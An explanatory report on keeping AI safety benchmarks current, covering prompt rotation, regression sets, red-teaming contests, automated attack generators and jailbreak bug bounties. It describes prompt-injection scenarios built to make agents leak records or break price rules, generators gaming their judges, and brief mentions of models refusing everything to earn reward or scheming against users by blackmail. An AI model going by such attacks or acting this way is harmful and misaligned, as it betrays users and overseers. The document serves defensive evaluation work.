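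Three suppliers, which MLCommons chose from more than 25 candidates, wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts. Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* reports that the company worked on 12,000 prompts in English and French. MLCommons describes the 24,000 prompts as human-authored, but suppliers had to declare whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, so people may not have written every word. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, or at most 750 prompts across four languages, which seems a small number for a collection of this size.

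AILuminate's grades are not meant to be comparable over time. To earn the top grade, a model must give unsafe responses to no more than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on how the model compares with a reference, which is the worse of the two best-scoring models that are relatively open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 3% of prompts and the reference to 4%. The ratio is 0.75, so the chatbot is graded "Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 2%, the ratio rises to 1.5 and the same chatbot is graded only "Fair". Relative grades suit a buyer who wants to know what is achievable today, but anyone studying progress needs the underlying percentages.

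MLCommons also requires anyone who publishes results from a withdrawn version to call them obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. This prevents a developer from advertising an old score as current, but it doesn't make scores from different versions comparable.

In April 2026, MLCommons announced a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System to keep the benchmark fresh. The announcement combines existing features with planned ones:

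| | AILuminate 1.0 | April 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Reserve prompts that can enter the official set | Rotation driven by statistics on each prompt, with rebalancing across categories and difficulty |
| Writers | Contracted suppliers | Staff, volunteers from member organisations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists |
| Qualification | Suppliers chosen by proposal and interview | A documented qualification process for every contributor |
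| Human review | As needed | A measured share of prompts validated by qualified people, with targets |
| Records | Language, type of user and source of each prompt | Who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it |

MLCommons says it already has agreements with AI providers that allow it to submit thousands of prompts that would otherwise trigger their abuse-detection systems. It said that it was building the first working components of the rest "throughout 2026". The announcement doesn't report any rotation so far or specify how much information a prompt must lose before MLCommons retires it. MLCommons has promised a technical paper with the selection criteria, and outsiders will need it to judge whether the rotation rule is sound.

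Retiring test cases by their statistics can discard useful ones, because a prompt that tests a difficult boundary may look uninformative if automated judges disagree about it. MLCommons cites research by Messing (2026) that attributes 44–61% of the measurement variance in safety evaluations to disagreement between judges on individual items. It plans to send prompts on which automated judges disagree to qualified people for review instead of dropping them.

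Letting more people write prompts should make the prompts more varied, but it is riskier because each writer knows part of the test. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have contributed to the working group behind AILuminate, so volunteers from member organisations could include employees of the developers being tested. MLCommons could let those employees write practice prompts but not official ones.

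### Single-use sets and price indexes

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* describes ArxivRoll, a system that builds single-use tests from recent papers and replaces all its cases every six months. ArxivRoll has no anchor cases that could be exposed, so comparability depends on the generator producing equally difficult tests each time.

To check this, the researchers generated a computer science test 32 times from the same papers and ran Llama 3 8B on each version. The standard deviation of its accuracy was below one percentage point for every type of question. This is only weak evidence that scores can be compared across periods, because the next period's test will draw on different papers, which could be harder. The model's accuracy was also only about 24–32%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and a model that guesses gets a stable score on any large test,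 however hard the questions are.

ArxivRoll also calculates how much better a model does on public tests than on private ones, but acknowledges that this figure has limited comparability. If the figure is based on accuracy, new models can be added but periods can't be compared. Rankings allow comparison between periods, but only for the same group of models. Because a single-use system never reuses its tests, it has to keep the models fixed to make that comparison.

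Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, propose that security benchmarks for AI agents should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as software, defences and attacks change. They warn against repeating the history of intrusion detection, where researchers used datasets from the 1990s for over a decade although these were obsolete within two years. They prefer a compromise that keeps some stable tasks for long-term comparison and adds a live set based on newly disclosed vulnerabilities and current contests. The index is still only a proposal from a 2026 workshop.

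A tester could link old and new tasks by running the same models on both in the same round, the way statisticians link two baskets of goods by pricing both in the same period. If the models fail 8% of the old tasks and 12% of the new ones on average, the tester can multiply later failure rates on the new tasks by two-thirds to continue the old series. This assumes that the new tasks raise every model's failure rate by the same ratio, which may well be wrong.

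The comparison with prices has other limits. Household surveys show how much people spend on food or rent, but testers have no comparable record of how often attackers use each technique, so the weights in a security index would be largely guesswork. An unchanged failure rate on the live tasks could mean that the model stayed the same or that it improved as fast as the attacks did. Customers mostly care about the live figure because it concerns the attacks they face now. Researchers who want to know whether models are improving need the stable tasks, which serve as anchors and will leak as other anchors do.

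### Cases that every model passes

If every current model passes all fifty versions of the furniture newsletter test, those versions provide almost no information about which model is safer, and retiring them would save money. Researchers routinely drop such cases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded cases on which their models did not differ, and Spagliardi and colleagues did the same when choosing short tests.

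A tester should first check that the models pass reliably. If ten models each have a 5% chance per attempt of failing a newsletter test, there is a 60% chance that all ten will pass on a single attempt. With ten attempts each, the chance that every attempt passes falls below 1%.

Even if the models are safe now, retiring the newsletters could hide a later relapse. Zhou points out that a product with a built-in language model can change its behaviour when the supplier updates the model, and also when the company edits its instructions to the model or the documents the model consults.

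The usual answer is a regression set, a collection of cases that earlier models passed. The tester reruns it after every update and leaves it out of the main score, because an average can easily hide a relapse. Five new failures in a set of 1,200 cases raise the failure rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within sampling error for a model that fails about 5% of cases, but five failures are obvious in a set where the tester expects none.

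Keeping a group of related cases is better than keeping a single example. If an update makes a model fail each newsletter 10% of the time, running one newsletter once will miss the regression 90% of the time, while running all fifty once will catch it 99.5% of the time if the results are independent.

The tester should also compare results case by case. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that could not be told apart with a 40-case test on any of the eight benchmarks. The two models in a pair still differed on a median of 1,052 individual cases. An updated model could likewise keep its overall score while failing cases that the previous version passed.

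Large regression sets will produce false alarms. If a model fails each of 2,000 cases once in 1,000 attempts, a typical run will contain two failures even when nothing has changed. Running each failed case another twenty times will usually show whether the model fails it only rarely or has started failing it often again, though for the most serious harms even a rare failure deserves attention.

Secrecy matters less for regression cases than for scored ones, because a new failure is informative even on a case the developer knows. The developer can therefore keep a copy of the regression set and run it every night, though the tester may want to hold back a few variants.

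Amazon's (2025) report on the first Nova models describes in-house benchmarks that combine both purposes. Staff kept updating them with results from evaluations and red teaming, partly to avoid overfitting and partly to make sure that known risks did not return. A combined set is convenient for a developer, but old, solved cases will accumulate and lower the overall failure rate unless the developer counts them separately. Amazon also collected examples similar to the weaknesses it found, for use in later training. Unless it kept these examples well separated from its test cases, a good result could partly reflect training on near-copies of the tests.

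Regression sets become expensive to run if nobody prunes them. A tester that retires 1,800 cases a year and keeps them all will have 9,000 after five years. The tester could remove near-duplicates, and run a random sample after minor updates and the whole set before major releases. It should permanently keep cases where one failure could do severe harm. If several models start failing again on the same kind of attack, the tester should write new cases of that kind and add them to the scored set.

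## Contests and automated generators as sources of new test cases

A tester that replaces 1,800 test cases a year needs a steady supply of attacks that current models don't resist. Its own staff can write some, but a small team will eventually repeat itself. The tester can also get attacks from public contests, which pay outsiders for attacks that work, and from automated generators, which are AI models trained to attack other models. Somebody still has to choose which successful attacks to keep and turn them into test cases by building the situation, defining the forbidden outcome and writing the judging rule.

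### From scenario to benchmark

Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge on its Arena platform from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers turned the challenge into a benchmark.

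They began by writing 44 scenarios, each with an AI agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow, a goal for the attacker and criteria for success. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and participants had to make it reveal the record of someone other than the current user. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each.

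The agents ran on 22 models, some of them unreleased, from eight companies. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't target a model with a poor reputation. Participants could attack through the chat or hide instructions in data the agent would read, and they saw each response immediately. New scenarios arrived in four weekly waves, so people who joined late had scenarios that no one had broken yet.

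An AI judge gave the first verdict on each attack, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British and American government AI institutes. But participants had a reason to appeal only when the judge wrongly rejected an attack, so the attacks it wrongly accepted stayed in the data.

Perhaps for this reason, Zou and colleagues ran a stricter AI judge over the successful attacks before choosing any for the benchmark. They then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of scenario and model, so that an easy scenario couldn't fill the benchmark by itself. They kept 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 for 44 scenarios and 22 models, so most combinations must have supplied all five.

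The researchers ran these attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, models failed in 20–60% of scenarios, and with ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all of them. Such high rates are expected because the set contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. They reflect skilled attackers' best work and would greatly overstate how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

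In a later and narrower Gray Swan contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants could attack only by hiding instructions in material the agent reads (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*). A successful attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and an AI judge scored its reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. The organisers chose the pass mark of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one's data.

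### What the attacks cost

Both contests look remarkably cheap if prize money is the only cost.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | about $86 | about $86 |
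| Prize money per success | about $2.80 | about $4.60 |
| Attacks kept for a benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |
| Prize money per attack kept | about $37 | about $15 |

The second contest paid more per successful attack but less per attack kept, because its organisers kept 31% of successful attacks, compared with about 8% in the first contest. Which contest is cheaper therefore depends on whether a tester wants many successful attacks or a good selection of them.

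All of these figures understate the full cost. Gray Swan also had to design the scenarios, build the simulated tools, maintain the platform and run the models, and government experts spent time on appeals. The largest omission is probably the participants' time. If each attempt took two minutes, which is only a guess, participants in the second contest worked about 9,000 hours and earned an average of about $4.40 an hour.

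The average of $86 per participant is also misleading because the 50 most active participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. If prizes had been proportional to successes, those 50 people would have received about $700 each on average, and the other 414 about $12 each.

Some people compete for reasons other than money. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company, who started attacking models on the Arena for fun. In almost a year he competed in more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. Enthusiasm like his makes contests cheap, but no contract can guarantee it, and it may not last once the models become hard to beat.

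### How scoring rules steer effort

The Agent Red Teaming Challenge gave prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Each type of prize encourages different behaviour.

Suppose a participant has one working attack and a free evening. She can adapt the attack to other scenarios and models, where she expects eight more successes, but other participants have already broken all of those models. Or she can look for a new kind of attack, with a 10% chance of being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario.

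| Prize rule | Expected reward for adapting | Expected reward for searching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 per success | $40 | $0.50 |
| $200 for a first break | $0 | $20 |
| Both | $40 | $20.50 |

Even with both prizes, she does better by adapting a known attack. Searching for a new one would pay more only if the first-break prize exceeded $395. Flat payments for each success therefore produce many variants of known attacks unless the prize for a discovery is very large.

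Variants have some value. If an attack on a mailbox also works on a calendar and a code repository, the tester learns that the weakness is general. But the hundredth variant usually adds little. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, one participant contributed 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For a tester that needs new ideas, these count as one important discovery.

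The organisers removed duplicates before counting, but only when the text, model and scenario were all identical, so changing a single word made an attack count as new. The benchmark's limit of nine attacks per model and scenario doesn't solve this, because the same template can take a place in every combination where it works.

Prizes for speed suit a developer that wants to learn of failures before a release date, but they favour techniques that participants already know, because unfamiliar ones take longer to try. Prizes for the first break encourage discovery but give other participants less reason to continue once somebody has won. Combining several kinds of prize, as the 2025 challenge did, therefore seems sensible, though the right balance depends on what the tester needs.

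A contest could also set a fixed sum for each combination of model and scenario and divide it equally among everyone who breaks that combination. With $300 at stake, a hundred winners would get $3 each and two winners $150 each. Participants would move towards the difficult combinations without the organisers having to predict which ones those are. This rule still wouldn't reward a new technique used on an easy model. To reward that, a judge would have to sort attacks by technique, and participants would argue about the results.

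### What contest success rates can compare

Attack success rates in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models received about 12,000 and 19,600 attempts, so chance can't explain the seventeenfold difference, though uneven effort by attackers might explain part of it.

Two equally vulnerable models can show different success rates in a contest if experts make a larger share of the attempts on one of them. Suppose experts succeed on 5% of attempts and beginners on 1%. If experts make half the attempts on the first model and a tenth of those on the second, the success rates will be 3% and 1.4%. Hiding the models' names reduces this problem at the start, but participants can switch models freely once they have seen some responses. If they earn money for every success, they have a good reason to stay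 with whichever model fails most often.

Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different false names for each participant, which made the default choice effectively random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the researchers found no clear relationship between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who attacked it. This suggests that differences in the number of attackers did not distort the results, but it doesn't rule out an effect from differences in their skill, which matter more when 50 people do most of the attacking. The large gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably real. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) is much less certain, because attempts by the same person are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attempts.

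When a model joins a contest can also affect how often attacks on it succeed. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 challenge late, after participants had practised on other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

Participants also reuse attacks across models, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer separate discoveries. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 benchmark attacks on all 13 models and two others to measure how well attacks transfer. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. None of the 276 that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats a strong model is therefore much more useful to a tester than one that beats a weak model, although a prize per success pays the same for both.

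Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model they had first worked on. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half still worked. Testers should expect this whenever they select attacks based on one success, because some of those successes were luck. Running each attack several times before adding it to a test set would remove the least reliable ones.

The transfer results are also slightly unfair to the weaker models, because more of the attacks came from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the set and Opus 4.5 on 2.5%. If half of the 344 attacks collected from Gemini still worked on it, they would account for more than 6 of its 45 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the 44 attacks collected from Opus 4.5 would account for 0.8 of its 2.5 points. Testers can avoid this by excluding the attacks collected from each model from that model's score, which would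 not change the ranking of these two.

Comparing one contest with another is harder still. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4% for the 2025 challenge and 3.2% for the later contest, but the later contest used newer models, different participants and a stricter definition of success, so these rates don't show whether models improved. For the 2025 challenge, Zou and colleagues report an average rate of 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions, and one session can include several attempts.

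Contest rates are also a poor estimate of how often real attacks will succeed. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers can rarely do. The organisers also asked developers to turn off the additional filters that often protect their products. Both choices push the success rate up. They are reasonable in a contest meant to find weaknesses in the models themselves, but a customer would be wrong to read "0.5%" as the risk of using the finished product.

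### Who receives the attacks

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave different groups different parts of the data:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| Participating developers | All attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| British and American government AI institutes | The full dataset |
| Other researchers | Evaluation on the full benchmark on request |
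| The public | The test software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that worked on no closed model |

Developers need the attacks to repair their models. The cautious public release lets outsiders inspect the environments and try their own attacks without giving criminals a list that works on the leading products. The 95 public attacks do not work on those products, so they are harmless to them but also nearly useless for testing them.

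Sharing attacks with developers also makes the benchmark go out of date, because its curated attacks come from the same data as the shared ones. Dziemian and colleagues list how many benchmark attacks came from each model, and the table uses these counts to estimate how much of the benchmark each developer would have received. It covers four developers that helped design the scenarios and assumes that each got everything the sharing rule allows.

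| Developer | Attacks on its own closed models | Attacks on open-weight models | Share of the 2,679 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 587 | 957 | 58% |
| Anthropic | 337 | 957 | 48% |
| OpenAI | 272 | 957 | 46% |
| Meta | 0 | 957 | 36% |

To compare the four on attacks that none of them had received, a tester could use only the 526 collected from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Some of those may still be close copies of attacks in the shared files, because participants reused their own templates.

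This matters outside the laboratory because developers publish their scores on Gray Swan's tests. According to Gray Swan (2026), developers use its benchmarks in their safety evaluations before release, and 11 recent system cards (the documents that describe a model's risks and safeguards) cite the company. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that the figures given earlier for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (2.0% and 20.0% after fifteen attempts) come from a later Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The figure for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 5.5%. To interpret these figures properly, a customer would need to know which developers had already received attacks like those in the test.

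A tester can use some of the attacks to repair models and hold back the rest as a valid test. Withholding everything that a random fifth of the participants wrote would keep each person's variants of an attack together. Withholding a random fifth of individual attacks would not be enough, because the developer would receive near-copies of them in the other four-fifths. Splitting by participant would still be imperfect, since participants can learn the same tricks from each other.

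What happened to the attacks from the 2025 challenge is less clear. Zou and colleagues write in one place that they plan to release the test cases publicly alongside a private leaderboard, and in another that they intend to keep the benchmark as a private leaderboard and update it through future contests.

### Repeated rounds and a shrinking pool of attackers

To deal with ageing test cases, Gray Swan reruns its contest with new scenarios and the latest models. Dziemian and colleagues planned to update their benchmark every quarter. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company's first open-weight model, lists more frequent rounds than planned, in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

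Frequent rounds keep the attacks current, but a fall in the success rate from one round to the next is hard to interpret. The models may have become safer, the scenarios may be harder to attack, or the best participants may not have taken part. Testing stored older models on the new scenarios would help separate the first two explanations. It would reveal little about the third, because it can't show what attacks the absent participants would have thought of.

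In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a $300,000 contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The prize money was seven and a half times that of the earlier contest, and new scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored it, so some of the companies paying for the prizes also developed the models under attack. Reflection lists Beam as a participant in its November report but gives no results for it. It is therefore still unclear whether the larger prizes produced more new kinds of attack or only more attacks.

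The results may not be comparable with the earlier ones in any case. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models on the public Arena now have their guardrails on, and Reflection describes the contest's targets as production agent systems. Success rates could therefore fall even if the underlying models were as vulnerable as before. Such a contest gives better information about the products people use, but makes it harder to tell whether training has improved the models.

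Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could break some models within minutes and usually broke even the strongest within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because participants have to configure the environment and place instructions where the agent will find them.

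The size of the community is little help in judging this. Fredrikson put it at about 15,000, based on participation in the Arena's online chat group, and said it would be shrinking without Gray Swan's efforts to keep people interested. In December, Gray Swan (2026) reported more than 23,000 red-teamers, though it may have counted people differently. Only 464 took part in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and 50 of them did most of the work.

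As models become harder to attack, participants get less reward for their time. At an attack success rate of 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a participant needs about 12 attempts for each success. At 0.5% against Opus 4.5, a participant needs about 200, or almost seven hours at two minutes each. A contest that still paid a few dollars per success would attract hardly anyone to the strongest model, so its low success rate would partly reflect a lack of competent attackers.

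Gray Swan is trying to train replacement testers. Its new Arena has beginner challenges between major contests, certificates, and a route into paid testing for the best performers. Fredrikson thinks even an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. These arenas may be a good use of scarce experts, but attacks found there are less likely to reach a public benchmark.

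### Automated generators

An automated generator is an AI model that writes attacks, observes how the target responds and tries again. Its training rewards successful attacks. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trains its generator, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. If defenders didn't have to finish the task, they could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

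Contests and generators have roughly opposite strengths:

| | Contest | Automated generator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Prizes, design and judging in every round | Often high for training, low for each further attack |
| Volume | Limited by people's time | Limited mainly by computing power |
| Variety | Many people, although a few write most attacks | Tends to repeat whatever has earned a reward |
| Dependence on the judge | Participants can appeal against mistakes | Training reinforces any mistake that earns a reward |

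The computing power used to train automated generators varies widely. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training jobs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, on 36,220 instructions they had created. The trained model produced more successful attacks than the original, even for goals it had not seen during training.

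Once trained, a generator can keep trying long after a person would give up. When Reflection hired Gray Swan to test Beam, the company's automated attacker, Shade, made up to 200 attempts at each of 250 scenarios covering weapons, hacking and other harmful content, for a total of at most 50,000. In Reflection's own red-teaming exercise, people with some automated help made a little over 2,000 attempts in 96 hours. At that pace, 50,000 would take about 2,400 hours.

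Reflection also tested Beam against one fixed prompt injection, the standard attack from an older public benchmark, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. Five of the ten other models in the comparison failed less than 1% of the time, so the attack now barely distinguishes between those five. Shade's individual prompt injections also seldom worked on Beam, but by continuing to try, it found a successful attack in most scenarios. A generator that adapts to its target can keep producing useful test cases after a fixed attack has stopped being useful.

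The most impressive comparison with people comes from OpenAI, which built a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and set GPT-Red against its older model GPT-5.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. The gap is large enough that GPT-Red is probably a very strong attacker. But if the human figure comes from the original Arena contest, the comparison favors GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 joined only in the second main wave and received fewer attempts than any other model, and participants did not have to try every scenario.

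OpenAI has included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of its released models since GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is progress against those attacks, but it also means that GPT-Red in its present form has almost stopped producing useful direct test cases for Sol. Other attacks still succeed. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a stronger set of injections still work, and Sol has a 20.0% failure rate on Gray Swan's outside benchmark of indirect attacks. A developer that measures progress only with its own generator will therefore tend to stop finding failures while its models still have weaknesses.

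#### More attacks can mean fewer ideas

Automated generators easily produce thousands of versions of the same attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities tested two generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith broke a small model on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer broke it on 33% and produced 4,282.

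The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on three kinds of attack that neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance (treating the results as independent, the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 41 percentage points). The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried, which makes it more believable.

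Their explanation is that a generator finds something that works and then keeps using it. Both generators included checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Like the contest participant who submits 63 near-copies, a generator repeats itself because it is rewarded for each success.

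The researchers' alternative, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the generator an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it hasn't used before. Agents trained with PIPETTE resisted standard attacks more than 99.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE also trains agents to check whether each action serves the user's request, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from more varied attacks.

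#### The judge decides what the generator learns

A generator optimises for whatever its judge scores as a success. If the judge in the furniture-newsletter test counted every outgoing email as a leak, the generator could learn to make the assistant send blank messages. The measured success rate would be high, but the tester would have thousands of useless cases.

Judges can also be too narrow. Padmakumar and colleagues note that many generators are rewarded by content-safety models, which recognise offensive or criminal text but were trained on few examples of malware or stolen data. A generator trained this way might learn only to make models swear, if that is the easiest way to earn a reward. In their own system, a large language model writes a marking guide for each goal, and another model uses it to judge the responses. For goals held back from training, they measured success with detectors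 that had played no part in the rewards. The trained generator still did better, which is fairly good evidence that it had learned more than how to score well with one judge.

Where possible, the safest judge is a program that checks what happened, such as whether calendar entries left the mailbox. Harmful text usually can't be checked this way, so testers need people to review a sample of the successes. This review should use a different judge from the one that supplied the rewards, since the original judge will again accept the outputs it wrongly rewarded.

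Generators also don't remove the need for human attackers. Gray Swan trains Shade partly on techniques from the Arena contests, which Shade then varies and repeats. Training can also bias a generator, because one trained against a single family of models may miss weaknesses that only another family has. Reflection notes that the version of Shade that tested Beam for prompt injection had been trained against Claude models, and advises caution in comparing different models' results.

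A tester choosing between two collections of attacks can estimate the variety in each by drawing 200 attacks at random from each and sorting them by technique. The number of techniques that appear exactly once, divided by 200, is a standard estimate of the chance that the next attack will use a technique not yet in the sample. If four techniques appear once, that chance is about 2%, and reading further will mostly turn up repeats. If 60 appear once, it is about 30%, and the collection is much more useful even if it is smaller. The method works equally well for contests and generators, provided whoever sorts the attacks can recognise the same trick in different words.

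## Bounties offered by model developers

A bounty usually stays open, unlike a contest, which closes on a set date and has participants compete with each other for prizes. The developer pays a bounty only when somebody reports a failure that meets its conditions, so the searcher risks working for nothing. A testing contractor earns a fee for the work itself, even after a month of searching without finding a failure.

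AI developers took the idea of bounties from software security, where companies pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw in code or configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner never allowed, such as reading another customer's chats. A model failure is unsafe behaviour by the model itself, which can happen even when all the code works as intended. The furniture newsletter case has features of both, because a stranger ends up with private data, as in an ordinary break-in, even though the code has no errors.

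### Why model failures are harder to pay for

Google began paying for flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the usual bounty rules fit these products badly. A language model takes its inputs, and much of its configuration, in ordinary language, so people can disagree about whether an answer is a bug. A jailbreak also tends to affect only the session of the user who wrote it, so Google finds it hard to judge the harm.

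Model failures are hard to reproduce because the same input can produce different responses, even with the same model and settings. When Google's staff can't reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a reviewer who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure, and needs about 300 tries to bring that chance below 5%. If the failure happens half the time, five tries are enough. Closely related models can also respond differently, and later training can make a failure disappear and come back.

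Model failures are also harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. A corrected permission check usually stays fixed, but a model trained against one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to countless others, and Google thinks it may be impossible to prevent them all. With so many possible jailbreaks, it is hard to decide whether two reported ones are duplicates, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw.

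In the first year, Google received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, similar to the rate across all of Google's bounties. This rate may make the difficulties Google described look milder than they are, because Google had excluded jailbreaks from the start and could reward only the reports most like software flaws.

### Current terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

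OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for problems that could cause harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its Bio Bounty Program, which grew out of an earlier bounty on GPT-5.5, pays for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 on 9 July 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen users' inputs to Claude and its replies. SecurityWeek reports the amounts Google offers, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the scope of Google's bounties.

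| Programme and date of terms | Scope | Exclusions | Maximum reward | Admission | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and other content-policy bypasses without a demonstrable safety impact | Not given in the launch post | Public | Prompt injections must work at least 50% of the time; other harmful agent actions need plausible and material harm |
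| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks, for GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 since 27 July 2026 | $50,000 | Application and confidentiality agreement | Defeating a fixed biosafety challenge |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Technical vulnerabilities, which have their own programme | $35,000 | Application and confidentiality agreement | Detailed answers to a set of harmful questions, which Anthropic grades by an internal rubric |
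| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program, October 2025 | Rogue actions, leaks of user data, phishing, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content; hallucinations | $20,000 before bonuses | Public | A clear security impact |

No programme in the table guarantees payment for a jailbreak that extracts a single dangerous answer. The public programmes exclude it, and the private ones require a technique that works on every question. That restriction makes sense given Google's difficulties, because a fixed list of questions defines the failure and a universal jailbreak is much easier to tell from a trivial variant, but it leaves out a great deal. The forum post also proposes that every developer reward reports of a model scheming against its users, for instance by blackmailing them. OpenAI might accept such a report as some other harmful action by an agent, but a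 researcher couldn't be sure in advance.

Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for attacks on an unreleased defence. It raised the offer to $25,000 in 2025, in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and now offers $35,000. The increases may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, or that developers now consider them more dangerous.

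Security flaws can earn much more. OpenAI's security bounty paid between $200 and $20,000 when it opened in 2023, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced a new maximum of $100,000. OpenAI last raised payouts on 2 November 2026. Critical flaws in core products can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The maximum before bonuses has not changed since 2025, but the midpoints of the payout ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

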